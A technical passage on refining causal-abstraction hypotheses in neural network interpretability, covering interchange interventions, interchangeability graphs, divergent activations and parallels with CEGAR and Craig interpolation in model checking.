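In CEGAR, the tool finds a counterexample by searching the whole abstraction, and replaying the counterexample identifies the abstract state to split. With interchange interventions, a researcher has to choose which base–source pairs to run, and when one fails, the wrong output is not enough to identify which part of the hypothesis to change. A refinement loop for interpretability therefore has to start by searching for failures and then diagnosing them.

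### Choosing which pairs to test

The most thorough search tests every pair of prompts. Li and colleagues did this for 512 prompts in which people fill containers with liquids and the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct has to recall who filled a particular one. Each prompt can be the source for the other 511, which gives 512 × 511 = 261,632 directed swaps, and each swap requires a separate run of the network from the swapped layer onwards. The number of swaps grows with the square of the number of prompts, so 1,024 prompts would require more than a million. The search finds every failure that a single swap between those prompts can produce, but not failures on other prompts or failures that appear only when several variables take their values from different sources.

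Random sampling takes less compute and gives an unbiased estimate of IIA, but it tends to miss rare failures. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a similar problem. Applied here, it implies that if a share ρ of all swaps fails, about ln(1/β)/ρ random tests will find at least one failure with probability 1 − β. For a 95 per cent chance, that is roughly 3/ρ tests, or about 300 if one swap in 100 fails and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 does.

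Once a researcher has found one failure, testing similar pairs can find others quickly. In the earlier network whose hidden layer carries o3 and o4, every failure of the hypothesis with the single variable M has the same source, in which o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false. Keeping that source and changing the base produces a failure every time, compared with one time in eight for random sampling. No more failures turn up if the researcher keeps the base and changes the source instead. This difference also helps with diagnosis, because it shows that the failure depends on something in the source.

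*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) applies a related method to circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that supposedly carry out a task. It looks for inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full network's. A well-known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name failed on a significant fraction of inputs and did especially badly on certain subtasks. An average score would not show this concentration. Searching near known failures distorts the measured failure rate, a problem that *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses by reweighting the results. Such a search is also unlikely to find failures that have nothing in common with the known ones.

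A researcher with rival hypotheses can choose pairs of base and source inputs on which their predictions differ. Li and colleagues point out that two formulas solve their logic task equally well: (o1 AND o2) OR o3, and (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3). The formulas give the same answer on all eight inputs, so the network's ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish them. Suppose a site carries o1 AND o2 under one hypothesis and o1 OR o3 under the other. Take a base with all three inputs false and a source with o1 and o2 true and o3 false. If the site's value from the source replaces its value in the base, the first formula gives "true". The second gives "false", because its other half, o2 OR o3, keeps the base's value.

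The two predictions differ on 20 of the 64 pairs. A random pair therefore has a 31 per cent chance of separating the hypotheses, while any of those 20 is certain to refute one hypothesis under that alignment.

Khanzadeh and colleagues measured the savings on image classifiers. Each image contained three digits, and large digits were always close to red and small ones close to green, so ordinary images could not show whether a network used shape or colour. Their procedure, Interventional Separation Selection, runs interventions for which the remaining hypotheses predict different results. Most of these interventions recoloured or replaced a digit instead of swapping activations, and larger colour changes had a higher cost. On average, the procedure needed 13.6 interventions per image, at a total cost of 4.0. Choosing at random among interventions with differing predictions raised the cost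 to 5.3, and choosing at random among all interventions raised it to 33.9. Most of the saving therefore came from skipping interventions for which every hypothesis made the same prediction.

The gain from choosing interventions by disagreement depends on the set of candidate hypotheses. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) proves that with this method, the number of rounds needed to eliminate the false candidates grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The proof assumes that some feasible intervention always divides the remaining candidates into two clearly different groups of similar size. If each intervention can eliminate only one or two candidates, the number of rounds grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates.

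Disagreement also cannot expose an error that all the candidates share. Three of the 18 networks in the experiment by Khanzadeh and colleagues had a bypass, so changing a unit that every candidate relied on had no effect on the output. The candidates all made the same wrong prediction about that unit, so the procedure did not select it for testing. When the researchers allowed interventions on the unit and set a generous limit on testing, 97 per cent of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69 per cent of these errors. The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true model is among the candidates, and only tests chosen without regard to the candidates can show that this assumption is false.

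These costs suggest an order for the search:

1. Keep only the inputs that the unmodified network answers correctly.
2. Run a random sample of pairs, large enough to find the rarest failure that would matter.
3. For each failure, hold the source fixed and vary the base, then hold the base fixed and vary the source.
4. If there are rival hypotheses, add pairs on which their predictions differ.
5. Run every pair for a few hundred inputs that deserve closer study.

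### Five possible causes of a failure

The prediction for an interchange intervention relies on several assumptions, so one failure shows only that at least one of them is false. The following checks start with the one that takes the least effort and end with the high-level model, because revising that model is pointless if another assumption is false.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
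|---|---|---|
| The network's own task error | Run the base and the source without a swap | The network answers either one wrongly |
| The chosen site | Repeat the alignment search at other layers and token positions | The failure disappears at another site |
| The trained alignment | Retrain at the same site with more data, more steps or a larger subspace | The failure disappears on pairs not used in training |
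| Activations outside their normal range | Repeat the swap while keeping later activity within its normal range | The wrong output disappears |
| The high-level model | Look for a feature that the failing inputs share | The feature affects the output, and the model omits it |

Li and colleagues carry out the first check on both inputs, since an error on the source can mislead as much as one on the base. If the network wrongly computes o4 as false on the source, the swap transfers that wrong value. But a correct answer does not prove that every intermediate value is correct. When o3 is true on the source, the network answers "true" whatever it computed for o4, so an error in o4 passes the check. That error then makes the intervention fail when o3 is false on the base.

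A poor choice of site can make many interventions fail even if the high-level model is right. In the logic task, Li and colleagues found only a partial signal for o4 at one position in layer 5, but an almost perfect one at a later position in layer 7. Someone who tested only the earlier site might have concluded that the network did not compute o4. To avoid this mistake, they trained a separate alignment at each candidate layer and position.

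Insufficient training can have the same effect. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares an alternative to DAS with published DAS scores on a benchmark. The new method scored higher, which the paper attributes partly to more data and longer training. With equal data and training, the two methods performed about equally well. Some of the failures behind the published scores were therefore caused by the training rather than the hypotheses. Extra training needs its own checks, since an alignment can also pass for the wrong reasons.

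If a failure remains after all of these checks, the high-level model is the most likely cause. In the example with M, the failing pairs share a source, which points to the missing variable, o4.

### Activations outside their normal range

A swap combines parts of two sets of activations, and the network may never produce that combination by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* illustrates this with activations that fill a circle of radius r. One activation lies r to the right of the centre, and another lies r above it. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle. The paper proves that exhaustive swapping always produces points outside the original shape unless that shape is a box aligned with the axes.

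The paper also measured the effect in three common methods, including boundless DAS, using the Earth Mover's Distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. Swapped activations were farther from ordinary activations than two samples of ordinary activations were from each other.

The difference is often harmless, because later layers may ignore it, but it can also make an intervention fail. In one of the paper's examples, a small network chooses between classes A, B and C, and its choice also depends on a context value v. An intervention intended to produce A succeeds when v is below 0.75 but produces C when v is between 0.75 and 1. With ordinary activations, the network would not produce C when v is below 1. The intervention switches on a hidden unit that no ordinary input activates, and that unit's activity, together with v, is enough to change the answer.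 A researcher who saw only the unexpected C might revise a correct high-level model.

The paper suggests two ways to detect this. The first is to list any units that are active after the swap but inactive on every ordinary input. The second is to move the swapped activations to the nearest point in the normal range and rerun the rest of the network. In the example, the second method switches the hidden unit off, and the intervention no longer produces A in any context, so neither its successes nor its failures were evidence about how the network normally works.

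Measuring how far the swapped activations lie from ordinary ones is less reliable. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and tested whether detectors could identify the interventions that relied on those pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance. A better detector restricted each later unit to the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

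Liu and Chen scored their detectors on interventions that had given the right answer by the wrong route. The same rerun, which keeps the later units within their normal ranges, could also help diagnose a failure, although they did not test this use. If the wrong output disappears in the rerun, the swap itself probably caused it. If it persists, the cause may still be an unusual combination of normal values.

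When the swap caused the failure, retraining the alignment may help. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* tests a training objective that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of ordinary activations with the same high-level values. In a synthetic task, this reduced the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99 per cent. Alignments that kept swapped activations closer to ordinary ones also did better on classes outside their training data, which suggests that some of the failures there came from the swaps.

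### The interchangeability graph

A shared feature is easier to find when all the results are laid out together. Li and colleagues do this with an interchangeability graph, in which each input is a vertex. An edge connects two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output for every variable in the hypothesis. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them, so the hypothesis passes every test between different members of a clique.

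An experiment in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* shows why it matters to test in both directions. It used multiple-choice questions, some with their original answer labels and some with digits as labels. Swapping from a digit-labelled question into an original one moved the answer as intended on 92.4 to 95.8 per cent of pairs, but swapping in the opposite direction did so on only 45.3 to 49.3 per cent. The model answered 95.0 per cent of the digit-labelled questions correctly, so its errors cannot explain most of the gap.

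The graph for the hypothesis with M has eight vertices, one for each input, and 28 possible edges. A swap fails only if the source has o1 and o2 true and o3 false. That input has no edges, because swapping it with any other input fails in one direction. The other seven inputs form a clique with 21 edges. The graph's density, the share of possible edges that are present, is therefore 75 per cent. This is lower than the IIA of 87.5 per cent because a failure in either direction removes the edge. But the graph separates the one input on which the hypothesis is wrong from the seven on which it is exactly right.

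In larger graphs, a few stray failures can break up a group on which the hypothesis is otherwise accurate. Li and colleagues therefore accept any group with a density of at least 0.98. A group of 50 inputs can then be missing up to 24 of its 1,225 possible edges, but a group of ten or fewer must have every edge.

Finding the largest clique is NP-hard in general, like finding the coarsest split in CEGAR, and Li and colleagues also settle for an approximation:

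1. Rank the inputs by their number of edges and take the top ten as starting points.
2. From each starting point, keep adding whichever input leaves the group with the highest density, and stop when every possible addition would bring it below 0.98.
3. Keep the largest of the ten groups as a "bucket" and remove its members from the graph.
4. Repeat until the chosen number of buckets is reached or no group remains, and put the leftover inputs in a final bucket.

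This search can miss a larger group because it never removes an input it has added. Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which bucket an input outside the graph belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the division probably reflects a real difference between inputs rather than an accident of the sample.

A bucket shows where a hypothesis works, but its members may share several features, and the graph does not identify which one matters. The graph also represents the hypothesis under only one alignment, so a sparse graph can result from a bad alignment as easily as from a bad high-level model.

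### A failed alignment in Llama-3.1-8B

In one example, Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the alignment. The example uses RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate one fact about an entity from related facts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "People in Paris speak…" and kept those that the model completed correctly. They then used a variant of DAS called multi-task DAS (MDAS) to look for a subspace that carried the city's language. MDAS trains the subspace so that swapping it should both replace the base city's language with the source city's and leave the base city's country, continent, latitude, longitude and time zone unchanged.

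A preliminary search over layers and subspace sizes led to the choice of layer 14. On new pairs, the trained subspace had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 14.3 per cent. The filter had already removed the model's own errors, but the score could still be low because the layer was wrong, training had failed, or the model had no separate variable for language.

The interchangeability graph had only about 10 per cent of its possible edges. Its dense parts corresponded to English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98 per cent, while the remaining cities formed a loose group with a very low IIA. A classifier predicted the bucket of unseen cities with 90 per cent accuracy. Swaps mostly worked between cities with the same language and mostly failed across languages. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS left the other facts undisturbed only by collapsing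 the representation of language.

The 98 per cent scores are weaker evidence than they appear. If both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is "English" with or without the swap, so even a subspace that carried no information would pass. This fits the conclusion that the representation had collapsed, but it also means the two dense buckets are not evidence that the subspace encodes English or Spanish. They may stand out only because many cities in the sample share those languages. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a fifth Spanish-speaking, about 10 per cent of all pairs would fall within those two groups, which would account for the graph's density even if no swap between languages succeeded.

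The graph therefore shows that the learned subspace does not carry language in general, but it does not show whether a better subspace exists. A city's country largely determines its language, so it may be impossible to change one without the other. Retraining at layer 14 with only the first goal, changing the language, would help test this. If swaps between languages then succeeded, the layer would contain the information, and the second goal would be the likely cause of the collapse. If they still failed, it would be more likely that the layer lacks the information.

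### Testing one component at a time

The graph divides failures by input. We can also narrow down the cause by dividing the network into components and finding the one that the hypothesis describes wrongly. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* draws on abstract interpretation to provide a set of tests for this. Its authors include Nils Palumbo and Somesh Jha, and Jha also co-wrote the original CEGAR paper.

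The method treats the network as a chain of components and the interpretation as a program with the same number of steps. Let aᵢ be the network's activations after component i, and let fᵢ be step i of the program. A function αᵢ translates activations into the program's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. Let sᵢ be the symbols the program has computed after i steps when it runs on its own. The four main axioms are as follows.

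| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = sᵢ |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(aᵢ) = fᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final output stays the same when γᵢ(sᵢ) replaces aᵢ |
| Component replaceability | The network's final output stays the same when γᵢ(fᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁))) replaces aᵢ |

Under the prefix axioms, the program runs from the beginning, so errors can accumulate. Under the component axioms, each step takes the network's own translated activations as input, so an error in one step does not affect the test of the next. Each axiom allows failures on a small share ε of inputs, which the researcher estimates from test data. For a single input, the first component that violates prefix equivalence plays much the same role as the failure state in CEGAR's replay, because it is where the network and the program first diverge.

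Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a formula with five variables and ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁". The network must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses, and it did so with 99.76 per cent accuracy. They interpret the first block as separating the input into clauses, a set of 34 neurons in the second block as testing the formula on different assignments, and the output layer as answering "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active enough.

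The following values of ε are upper limits of 95 per cent confidence intervals. The first step made no errors on the test formulas, apart from the order of the two terms in a clause, but its upper limit is slightly above zero.

| Step of the interpretation | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the clauses | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
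| Test assignments | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Combine the results | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

The second step is the weak point, wrongly predicting the pattern of active neurons on about 18 per cent of formulas. These errors are hard to detect from the output, since replacing the component changes the final answer on only about 1 per cent of formulas. Several neurons often respond to the same formula, so an error about one of them may not change the answer.

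The table's reading of these neurons uses decision trees, which can represent cases where satisfying a particular assignment makes a neuron less active. In a simpler reading, each neuron becomes active when any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The simpler reading raises the second step's component-equivalence error from 0.182 to 0.309 but lowers its effect on the output from 0.013 to 0.003. A researcher who compared only outputs would therefore prefer the reading that describes the neurons less accurately.

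To test whether the axioms could locate a known fault, the researchers altered the first step to replace 1 per cent of clauses with random ones. With ten clauses per formula, this affects nearly one formula in ten. The component-equivalence error rose to 0.094 for the first step and stayed at 0.182 and 0.004 for the others, which correctly identified the faulty step. The prefix-equivalence errors rose at all three steps, to 0.096, 0.212 and 0.032, because the wrong clauses also affected the later steps.

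These tests use ordinary inputs. A researcher could extend the method by making the same comparisons after a swap, starting at the swapped component, but the translations would have to remain valid for swapped activations.

The translations can cause an apparent failure. For the first step, Palumbo and colleagues treat "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If the order had to match, ε would rise from almost zero to 0.849. For the second step, they count a neuron as active above 0.5, but set an active neuron to 2 when they translate the program's result back into activations. Without this amplification, replacing the component changes the answer on about 25 per cent of formulas instead of 1 per cent. A researcher therefore has to check that the translations on either side of a step with a high error are reasonable before revising the step.

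Testing components separately can also hide a failure. Suppose two parallel components carry out the same computation and the interpretation describes both wrongly. Replacing either one alone may leave the output unchanged, because the other still supplies the correct result, so both wrong descriptions pass component replaceability. Replacing both together would expose the error. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a more general axiom that covers every combination of components, but they have no efficient way to check all 2ⁿ combinations of n components.

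## Splitting a high-level variable

If the checks on site, alignment and activations don't explain a failure, the high-level model has to change. In CEGAR that change is always a split. Li and colleagues use failed interventions to reach a similar split in a language model, and their logic task is small enough that we can work out the expected failures by hand.

### The logic experiment

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and about 117 million parameters, to label sequences of six tokens, t₀ to t₅, as true or false. The correct label is o5 = (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where o1 is "t₂ differs from t₄", o2 is "t₀ differs from t₅" and o3 is "t₁ equals t₃". Each of these three inputs is true about half the time. Every prompt contains five labelled examples followed by the sequence to label. The training data contained only sequences and labels (20,000 examples according to the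 main text, 2,048 according to the appendix), so training did not require the network to compute o4 = o1 AND o2 as an intermediate step.

They deliberately began with a hypothesis with only one variable, o5, and used DAS to look for a one-dimensional subspace that carried it. DAS found an almost perfect alignment at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the network produces its answer there. It also found a partial alignment earlier, at token position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 78 per cent.

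The interchangeability graph for this earlier site fell into two groups. Swaps within a group nearly always gave the predicted answer, while swaps between the groups often did not. o4 was false in one group and true in the other, so Li and colleagues split o5 into o3 and o4.

They then repeated the procedure for o4. DAS found an almost perfect site for it at position 81 in layer 7 and a weaker one at position 78 in layer 5. The graph for the weaker site again had two groups, and o1 was false throughout the main one. They therefore split o4 into o1 and o2, which completed the formula.

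Both passes used a site where the alignment only partly succeeded. A site that carries the finished variable passes the tests but doesn't show how the network computed it. A weaker site may carry one of the values used in that computation, and its failures then show what is missing.

### Where the 78 per cent comes from

In a separate search, Li and colleagues located o3 at position 77, which the prompt format may explain. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point. If each token, comma, equals sign, label and line break takes one position, the five examples fill positions 0 to 69, and position 77 is the comma after t₃. By then the network has received t₁ and t₃ but not t₄ or t₅, so it can have computed o3 but not o1, o2 or o4.

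Suppose, then, that the site carries only o3, and that o1, o2 and o3 are independent and each true with probability 1/2. Write b for the base and s for the source. The hypothesis treats the site as carrying o5, so it predicts the source's answer, while the network combines the source's o3 with the base's o4:

predicted output = o4ₛ OR o3ₛ

actual output = o4_b OR o3ₛ

The two differ only when the source has o3 false and the base and source differ in o4. Since o4 is true with probability 1/4, two random inputs differ in it with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. Therefore

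IIA = 1 − (1/2)(3/8) = 13/16 = 0.8125

The eight possible inputs give the same result when every base–source pair counts once.

| Base and source | Pairs | Pairs on which the swap agrees with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same value of o4 | 40 | 40 |
| Different values of o4 | 24 | 12 |
| All | 64 | 52 |

A swap with no effect would agree on 34 of the 64 pairs, or 53 per cent, because the two inputs in those pairs have the same answer. The measured 78 per cent is far above this baseline and slightly below the calculated 81 per cent. A slightly imperfect alignment would be enough to explain the shortfall.

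The calculation also explains the shape of the graph. Inputs with the same o4 value all agree with each other, so they form two fully connected groups. Two inputs from different groups share an edge only if o3 is true for both, which holds for one such pair in four. Because the search allows a few missing edges, the larger group can also include some inputs where o3 and o4 are both true, about one for every fifty members.

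The second pass fits less neatly. By the same count, position 78 is t₄ itself, where the network can have computed o1 but not o2. If the site carries only o1, a swap intended to replace o4 fails when the source has o1 true, the base has o3 false and the two differ in o2. The IIA is then 87.5 per cent, compared with 81.25 per cent for a swap that does nothing. Swaps between inputs with o1 false always succeed, which matches the main group that Li and colleagues found. But swaps between inputs with o1 true succeed only 75 per cent of the time, whereas Li and colleagues describe both groups as having high accuracy. Swaps between inputs with the same o2 would always succeed.

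At position 77, the feature that separated the groups was the one the site lacked. At position 78, o1 marks the reported group, but the site appears to carry o1, and the missing variable is o2. Automating this step with a rule that adds whatever feature marks the group would therefore have added o1 and left out o2.

### The same split in model checking

The CEGAR example treated these formulas as a program, and its replay failed because the abstract state "o3 false" merged a state where o4 was false with one where o4 was true. Position 77 merges the same two cases, since it distinguishes inputs only by o3. Every failed swap at this position has a source with o3 false and a base whose o4 differs from the source's. When o3 is true, o4 does not affect the answer in either setting. Both procedures therefore need to distinguish o4 true from o4 false only when o3 is false. Li and colleagues do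 not draw this parallel, which follows from the two calculations.

The merger has a different cause in the language model, however. The program's abstraction left out o4, whereas the language model hypothesis has a variable, o5, that depends on o4. The failures show that the researcher has aligned o5 with a site that carries only part of it and lacks o4. The repair is still to name the parts separately, so that o3 and o4 can have different sites.

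The amount of work needed to find the split also differs. CEGAR needed one abstract path, whereas Li and colleagues had to run swaps between all pairs of sampled inputs before the o4 pattern appeared in the graph.

### Ruling out the equivalent formula

The first pass cannot exclude the equivalent formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3). If a network used this formula, replacing o3 at position 77 would change both halves, and the output would be (o1_b OR o3ₛ) AND (o2_b OR o3ₛ). This equals o4_b OR o3ₛ, as before, so the same swaps would fail and the same two groups would appear.

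The evidence against it is the almost perfect alignment for o4 at position 81. Swapping o4 alone should give o4ₛ OR o3_b. A network that used the other formula would have o1 OR o3 and o2 OR o3 as its intermediate results, and no swap of those gives the right answers. Counting over the 64 pairs gives these scores.

| What the swap replaces | Agreement with the prediction for o4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.25 per cent |
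| o1 OR o3 | 68.75 per cent |
| o2 OR o3 | 68.75 per cent |
| Both | 62.5 per cent |

Swapping these values does worse than leaving the network alone. An almost perfect score therefore supports the original formula, as Li and colleagues conclude.

A site could still hold o1 and o2 separately, in which case replacing both would give the predicted answer whichever formula the network used. This is less likely because the aligned subspace has only one dimension, and two independent bits would normally need two. A direct check would compare inputs in which only o1 is true with inputs in which only o2 is true. If the subspace carries o4, its activations should be about the same for both.

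The IIA for o5 would not be enough to distinguish o3 from o1 OR o3. A site that carried o1 OR o3 would have scored 75 per cent as a candidate for o5, which is about as close to the measured 78 per cent as the 81 per cent expected from o3. The grouping of inputs would have distinguished them, because the inputs for a site that carried o1 OR o3 would have divided according to o2 OR o3 instead of o4.

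### Values, variables and intermediate steps

"Splitting a variable" can mean several changes to a high-level model. Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any alignment. Marginalization drops variables, a variable merge combines several variables into one, and a value merge treats several values of a variable as the same. Each operation simplifies a detailed model, so reversing it gives a way to add detail to a simple one.

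| Operation to reverse | Resulting change | Example from the logic task | Tests it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value merge | Divide the values of a variable | Divide "o3 false" according to whether o4 is true | No new swaps, but different predictions for some old ones |
| Variable merge | Replace one variable with two | Replace a variable that holds the pair (o3, o4) with separate variables o3 and o4 | Swaps of o3 without o4, and swaps that take each from a different source |
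| Marginalization | Add an intermediate variable | Insert o4 between the inputs and o5 | Swaps at a site for o4 |

Geiger and colleagues apply all three operations to a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units compute max(x₁ − x₂, 0), max(x₂ − x₁, 0) and x₁ + x₂, and its output is half their total. They marginalize the sum unit, connecting x₁ and x₂ directly to the output, and merge the two difference units into one variable. They then merge that variable's values into a single bit, which records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting model outputs x₁ or x₂ depending on the bit. Reversing the value merge would restore the size of the difference, reversing the variable merge would restore the two difference units, and reversing the marginalization would restore the sum.

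Li and colleagues describe their revision as dividing o5, but o5 remains in the model as the output. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, the revision added intermediate variables. The earlier hypothesis had a single variable M, which copied o3, while the hidden layer carried both o3 and o4. Dividing M's value "false" in two would be enough to fix that hypothesis. M would then have three values, and every swap of the whole layer would give the predicted result.

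Dividing a value implies only that the site distinguishes two cases. Replacing M with separate variables o3 and o4 also implies that the network can change either one without the other. This may be false, for example, for a city's language and country in Llama-3.1-8B. So a researcher with evidence only for a new distinction should divide a value, and introduce a new variable only after swapping it separately.

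### Choosing among existing variables

In verification, the replay supplies two sets of states, and refinement must find a property that distinguishes them. One approach is to choose from the program's existing variables. In *SAT based Abstraction-Refinement using ILP and Machine Learning Techniques*, Clarke, Gupta and colleagues divide a circuit's variables into visible ones, which the abstraction records, and invisible ones, which it ignores. They refine the abstraction by making some invisible variables visible, and they look for the smallest set in which every dead-end state differs from every bad state on at least one variable.

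Their example has two dead-end states, (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0), and two bad states, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Only the second variable distinguishes (0, 1, 0, 1) from (0, 0, 0, 1), and only the fourth distinguishes (1, 1, 1, 0) from (1, 1, 1, 1). Separating (0, 1, 0, 1) from (1, 1, 1, 1) requires either the first or the third. The smallest separating set therefore has three variables.

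Integer linear programming, a method for finding the best whole-number solution under a set of constraints, gives the smallest separating set but takes a lot of computation. Building a decision tree takes less. The tree repeatedly picks the variable that best separates the dead-end states from the bad ones, and the variables it uses form the separating set, though not always the smallest one.

Real circuits have too many states to list, so the tool works from samples. It can also direct the sampling by using a solver to find a dead-end state and a bad state that the current set fails to separate. Directed sampling had an erratic effect on running time. With decision trees, it cut the time on one circuit from 2,072 seconds to 3, but in another test it raised the time from 85 seconds to 15,120.

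Choosing from existing variables can also add more variables than necessary. Suppose the available variables are o1 and o2, and the task is to separate inputs where o4 is true from the rest. The tool has to add both, because (true, true) differs from (false, true) only in o1 and from (true, false) only in o2. A single new property, "o1 and o2 are both true", would be enough, but it is not one of the available variables.

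### Craig interpolation

Craig interpolation constructs new properties. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, defines a separator for two formulas A and B that cannot both be true. It is a formula I that meets three conditions:

- A implies I.
- I and B cannot both be true.
- I contains only symbols that A and B share, apart from those of a background theory such as arithmetic.

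For a spurious counterexample, A describes the path up to some point and B describes the rest, up to the error. They contradict each other because no concrete execution follows the whole path. They share only the symbols that describe the state at the dividing point, so the separator is a statement about that state. It holds whenever the program has followed the path to that point, and it rules out continuing along the path to the error.

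In the logic program, let A state that o1 and o3 are false and that o4 = o1 AND o2. Let B state that o5 = o4 OR o3 and that o5 is true. The shared symbols are o3 and o4, and the only separator, up to logical equivalence, is "o3 and o4 are both false". The abstraction already records o3, so interpolation adds only the value of o4, which is the same distinction the replay produced.

Rümmer explains how a tool can compute separators for every step of a path together, so that each separator, combined with the next program step, implies the next separator. Adding all the separators to the abstraction removes every abstract error path of that length. Paths of other lengths may survive and require more refinement. Solvers usually extract separators from a proof of the contradiction. Such a proof tends to contain only the necessary facts, so the separators mostly exclude irrelevant variables.

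Separators that remove the same counterexample may not be equally useful. In one of Rümmer's examples, a loop starts with a = 0 and b = 1 and repeatedly replaces a with b and b with a + b. The aim is to prove that a is never negative. For a run of two iterations, both "b is at least 1" and "a and b are both at least 0" work as separators after the first iteration. If a and b are both at least 0, they will be again after the next iteration, so that property proves the claim for any number of iterations. But "b is at least 1" may not hold after the next iteration, because it allows a = −5 and b = 1, which makes the next b −4.

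### Classifiers as separators

Interpolation comes closest to the method of Li and colleagues when the separator is learned from examples. In *Interpolants as Classifiers*, Sharma, Nori and Aiken (2012) sample states that satisfy A and states that satisfy B, then train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to draw a boundary between them. A solver checks the boundary against all the states. If it finds one on the wrong side, they add that state to the training examples and retrain the classifier. The loop may never stop, but if it does, the boundary is a true separator.

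One of their programs increases x and y together any number of times, then decreases them together until x is 0. It has an error if y is not 0 at the end. The reachable examples (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the bad examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) give two boundary lines, 2y = 2x + 1 and 2y = 2x − 1. Moving these lines as close as possible to the reachable examples gives x = y, so four examples were enough to find a general rule that holds throughout both loops.

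Li and colleagues also use a learned separator, a classifier trained on the groups from the interchangeability graph. It uses logistic regression with a penalty that favours few features. The classifier takes either the truth values of o1, o2 and o3 or features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They test the sparse-autoencoder version on the held-out 20 per cent of the data. Their method has no solver, and no step searches all inputs for an exception.

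Hand-made features are easy to read, but they can reveal a distinction only if the researcher thought to include the features it depends on. The form of the classifier also limits which distinctions it can express. Logistic regression can express o4 in terms of o1 and o2 because it can require both to be true, but it could not express "exactly one of o1 and o2 is true" unless somebody supplied that as a feature.

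Sparse-autoencoder features do not depend on the researcher's guesses, and in the task about people filling containers, they predicted the groups better than the queried person's position did. But they can be much harder to name. In the example about the languages of cities, the highest-weighted features matched the languages only loosely, and looking at the cities in each group was more informative.

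An interpolant can use only shared symbols. Similarly, a new high-level variable should correspond to something the network represents at the point in question, and a label computed from the input may not. Features taken from the site meet this requirement, but they raise a puzzle in the logic task. Li and colleagues report that features at the aligned position predict which group an input belongs to, yet if position 77 comes before t₄ and t₅, nothing there can determine o4. Always choosing the larger group would be right for about 75 per cent of inputs, so only a much higher accuracy would show that the site carries more information than was assumed in the calculation.

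### Requirements for a good split

After a split, the high-level model should at least correctly predict the result of the intervention that failed. This is easy to achieve, so it is weak evidence for the split. A variable with a separate value for every input would pass every swap of a whole layer, but the model would only be a table of the network's answers. Manevich, Field and colleagues, in *Abstract Counterexample-based Refinement for Powerset Domains*, note the same problem in verification, where replacing the abstraction with the concrete system at every step removes any spurious counterexample but defeats the purpose of abstracting.

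After the split, the hypothesis should also still pass the tests it had already passed. CEGAR keeps its earlier progress automatically, but a researcher who revises a high-level model also rewrites its mechanisms, which can change correct predictions. Two of the changes in the logic task are safe. Inserting o4 leaves o5 the same function of the inputs, so predictions for swaps of o5 do not change. Splitting M's value "false" changes predictions only for swaps from the source where o1 and o2 are true and o3 is false, and all eight of those swaps had failed.

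The fair way to check this is to rerun the old interventions under both models and report results for the new ones separately. Comparing the two models' overall IIA is unreliable because Li and colleagues require agreement on every variable, so adding a correct variable can lower the score if its alignment is imperfect.

Finally, the split should add as little as possible. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Dividing "red" into "crimson" and "scarlet" would be accurate but misleading, because the bird pecks at both. Likewise, an interpretability hypothesis should not separate two values that lead to the same result under every intervention.

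### The smallest split

Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest refinement is NP-hard by showing that it is at least as hard as Partition into Cliques, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into the fewest groups such that every two members of a group share an edge. Dividing an interchangeability graph into the fewest groups on which a hypothesis is exact is the same problem, though apparently no paper in either literature notes this.

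The difficulty has a similar source in both settings. In the logic task at position 77, an input with o3 true and o4 false corresponds to CEGAR's irrelevant states. It is interchangeable with an input in which both are false and with one in which both are true, but those two are not interchangeable with each other. If compatibility were transitive, the groups would be obvious and no search would be needed.

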